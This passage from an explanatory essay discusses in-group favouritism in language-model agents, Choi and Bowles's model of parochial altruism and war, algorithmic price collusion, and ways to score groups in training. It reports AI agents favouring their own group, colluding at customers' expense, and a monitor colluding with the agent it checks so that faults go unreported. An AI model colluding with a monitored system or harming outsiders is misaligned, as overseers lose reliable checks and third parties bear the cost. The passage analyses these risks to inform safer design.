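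*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* tests how far language models' behaviour depends on what they have seen. Eight agents running the same model divided points over ten rounds. GPT-6 Astra split them evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But after reading an invented history in which each group had favoured itself, it gave members of its own group 5.6 more points out of 10 than outsiders. Its fairness among its own copies had depended on the even splits it saw there. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a gap of only 0.8 points after reading the same kind of history, so not all models are this susceptible. Neither model had been bred for helping, so these results are evidence about the risk but don't test released helpers directly.

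Willis and colleagues found another way for cooperation to fail. They mixed strategies written under Collective and Selfish instructions in groups of up to 256. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed among the Claude and GPT strategies when about 40 per cent of the players were Collective. The Collective strategies apparently tolerated some free riding and then stopped contributing, which protects the individual agent but still deprives the group of the benefit of their contributions.

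A developer can prepare helpful agents to deal with strangers by adding selfish bots to their groups that the program never copies. With one bot in a group of five, four copies of a helper earn 1.6 points each, while four copies of a selfish agent earn 1 each. With two bots, helpers still earn more than selfish agents would (1.2 points against 1), but with three they earn less (0.8 against 1). Up to two bots therefore expose the helpers to exploitation without making selfishness the better strategy. Conditional helpers can do better still by withholding help when bots are common. Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing agents with varied companions, since an agent that does well among others with similar goals may fail against a hostile one.

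### Altruism and hostility evolving together

Even a group that resists selfish members can harm outsiders. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) presents a model in which helping within groups and hostility between them evolve together. The model has 20 groups of 26 individuals, each either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Altruists give up some of their own payoff to provide a benefit that their group shares. Tolerant individuals gain from peaceful contact with other groups, and hostile ones forgo that gain. Only individuals who are both altruistic and hostile fight.

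In Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), everyone starts out selfish and tolerant. War is more likely when one group has many more fighters than the other, and that group is more likely to win. Fighters on both sides risk death, but the losing side also loses other members, and the winners' offspring fill the empty places.

Neither altruism nor hostility could persist without the other. The population spent most of its time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of individuals were hostile altruists and 24 per cent of contacts between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, hostile altruists made up two thirds of the population and three quarters of contacts were hostile. A switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations.

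Assortment is again the explanation. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so hostile altruists mostly defeat groups that have fewer of them. The winning group, in which hostile altruists are common, then fills the places it has won. Larger groups and more migration made groups more alike, which reduced both altruism and war deaths.

Choi and Bowles fixed group sizes and deliberately left out the peaceful route, in which altruistic groups send out more migrants. Their model therefore shows what can happen when conquest is the only way for a successful group to expand, not that group selection always needs war. The same condition holds in a training program where teams gain copies only by defeating other teams. Choi and Bowles also caution that there is no evidence for the genes their model assumes.

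### Favouritism and collusion

Language-model agents can favour their group without wars or selection. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. When agents could keep points for themselves, an arbitrary group label alone made most models give their own group only about 2 more points out of 10. After ten rounds in which groups favoured themselves, this favouritism grew by roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the OpenAI models. Agents then extended it to strangers with the same label.

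The effect nearly disappeared when the history was even-handed, and it reversed when the agent's own group had favoured the other side. So a developer who wants agents to treat outsiders well should look at what those agents see their group-mates do. Newcomers need particular attention, because on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models an established member got about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. The size of these effects varied with the prompt's wording, especially on weaker models.

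Favouritism might also affect what agents believe. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) raises the concern that agents given personas will discount useful information from members of other groups.

A group can harm outsiders even without hostility towards them. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, a word that usually means secretly working together at somebody else's expense. They describe German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, and by 9 per cent across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

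Suppose a training program put five such sellers in a group and scored the group on total profit. A seller that kept its price high would lose sales and help the other four, so it would be prosocial by the definition used here. Selection between groups would protect it just as it would protect an agent that clears a ditch, but customers would pay higher prices.

The same problem can affect safety checks. Some methods of overseeing AI use one system to find faults in another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may fail if the two systems collude. A developer who gave an agent and its monitor a shared score could reward the monitor for missing faults, so the monitor's score should instead depend on finding them.

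### Scoring groups against a fixed standard

A developer can reduce the incentive to harm rivals by scoring groups against a fixed standard instead of against each other. Suppose a group can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. If only two groups compete, the attack improves the attacker's lead by 2. If ten groups compete and each group's score is its lead over the average of the other nine, the attack lowers that average by only a third of a point, so the attacker's score falls by two-thirds of a point. A group can still raise its score by damaging something that all the groups use, because this hurts every rival at once. If each group's score depends only on its own output, none of these attacks raises it.

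But a fixed standard doesn't remove all competition if the number of places is also fixed. Suppose groups that earn at least 8 points keep their places, and copies of them replace the groups that fail. A group that pushes a rival below 8 points then opens a place that its own copy may fill. The developer can prevent this by filling empty places from a stored collection of earlier groups, or by running each group where it can't reach the others, but separate environments give the agents no practice in treating other groups well. A fixed standard also stops distinguishing between groups once they all pass, so the developer has to raise it from time to time.

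A fixed standard also does not protect people outside the groups. Five sellers can overcharge customers to reach a profit target just as easily as to beat another five sellers. To remove that incentive, the developer has to subtract the customers' losses from the group's score, which requires knowing who might be harmed and measuring the harm.
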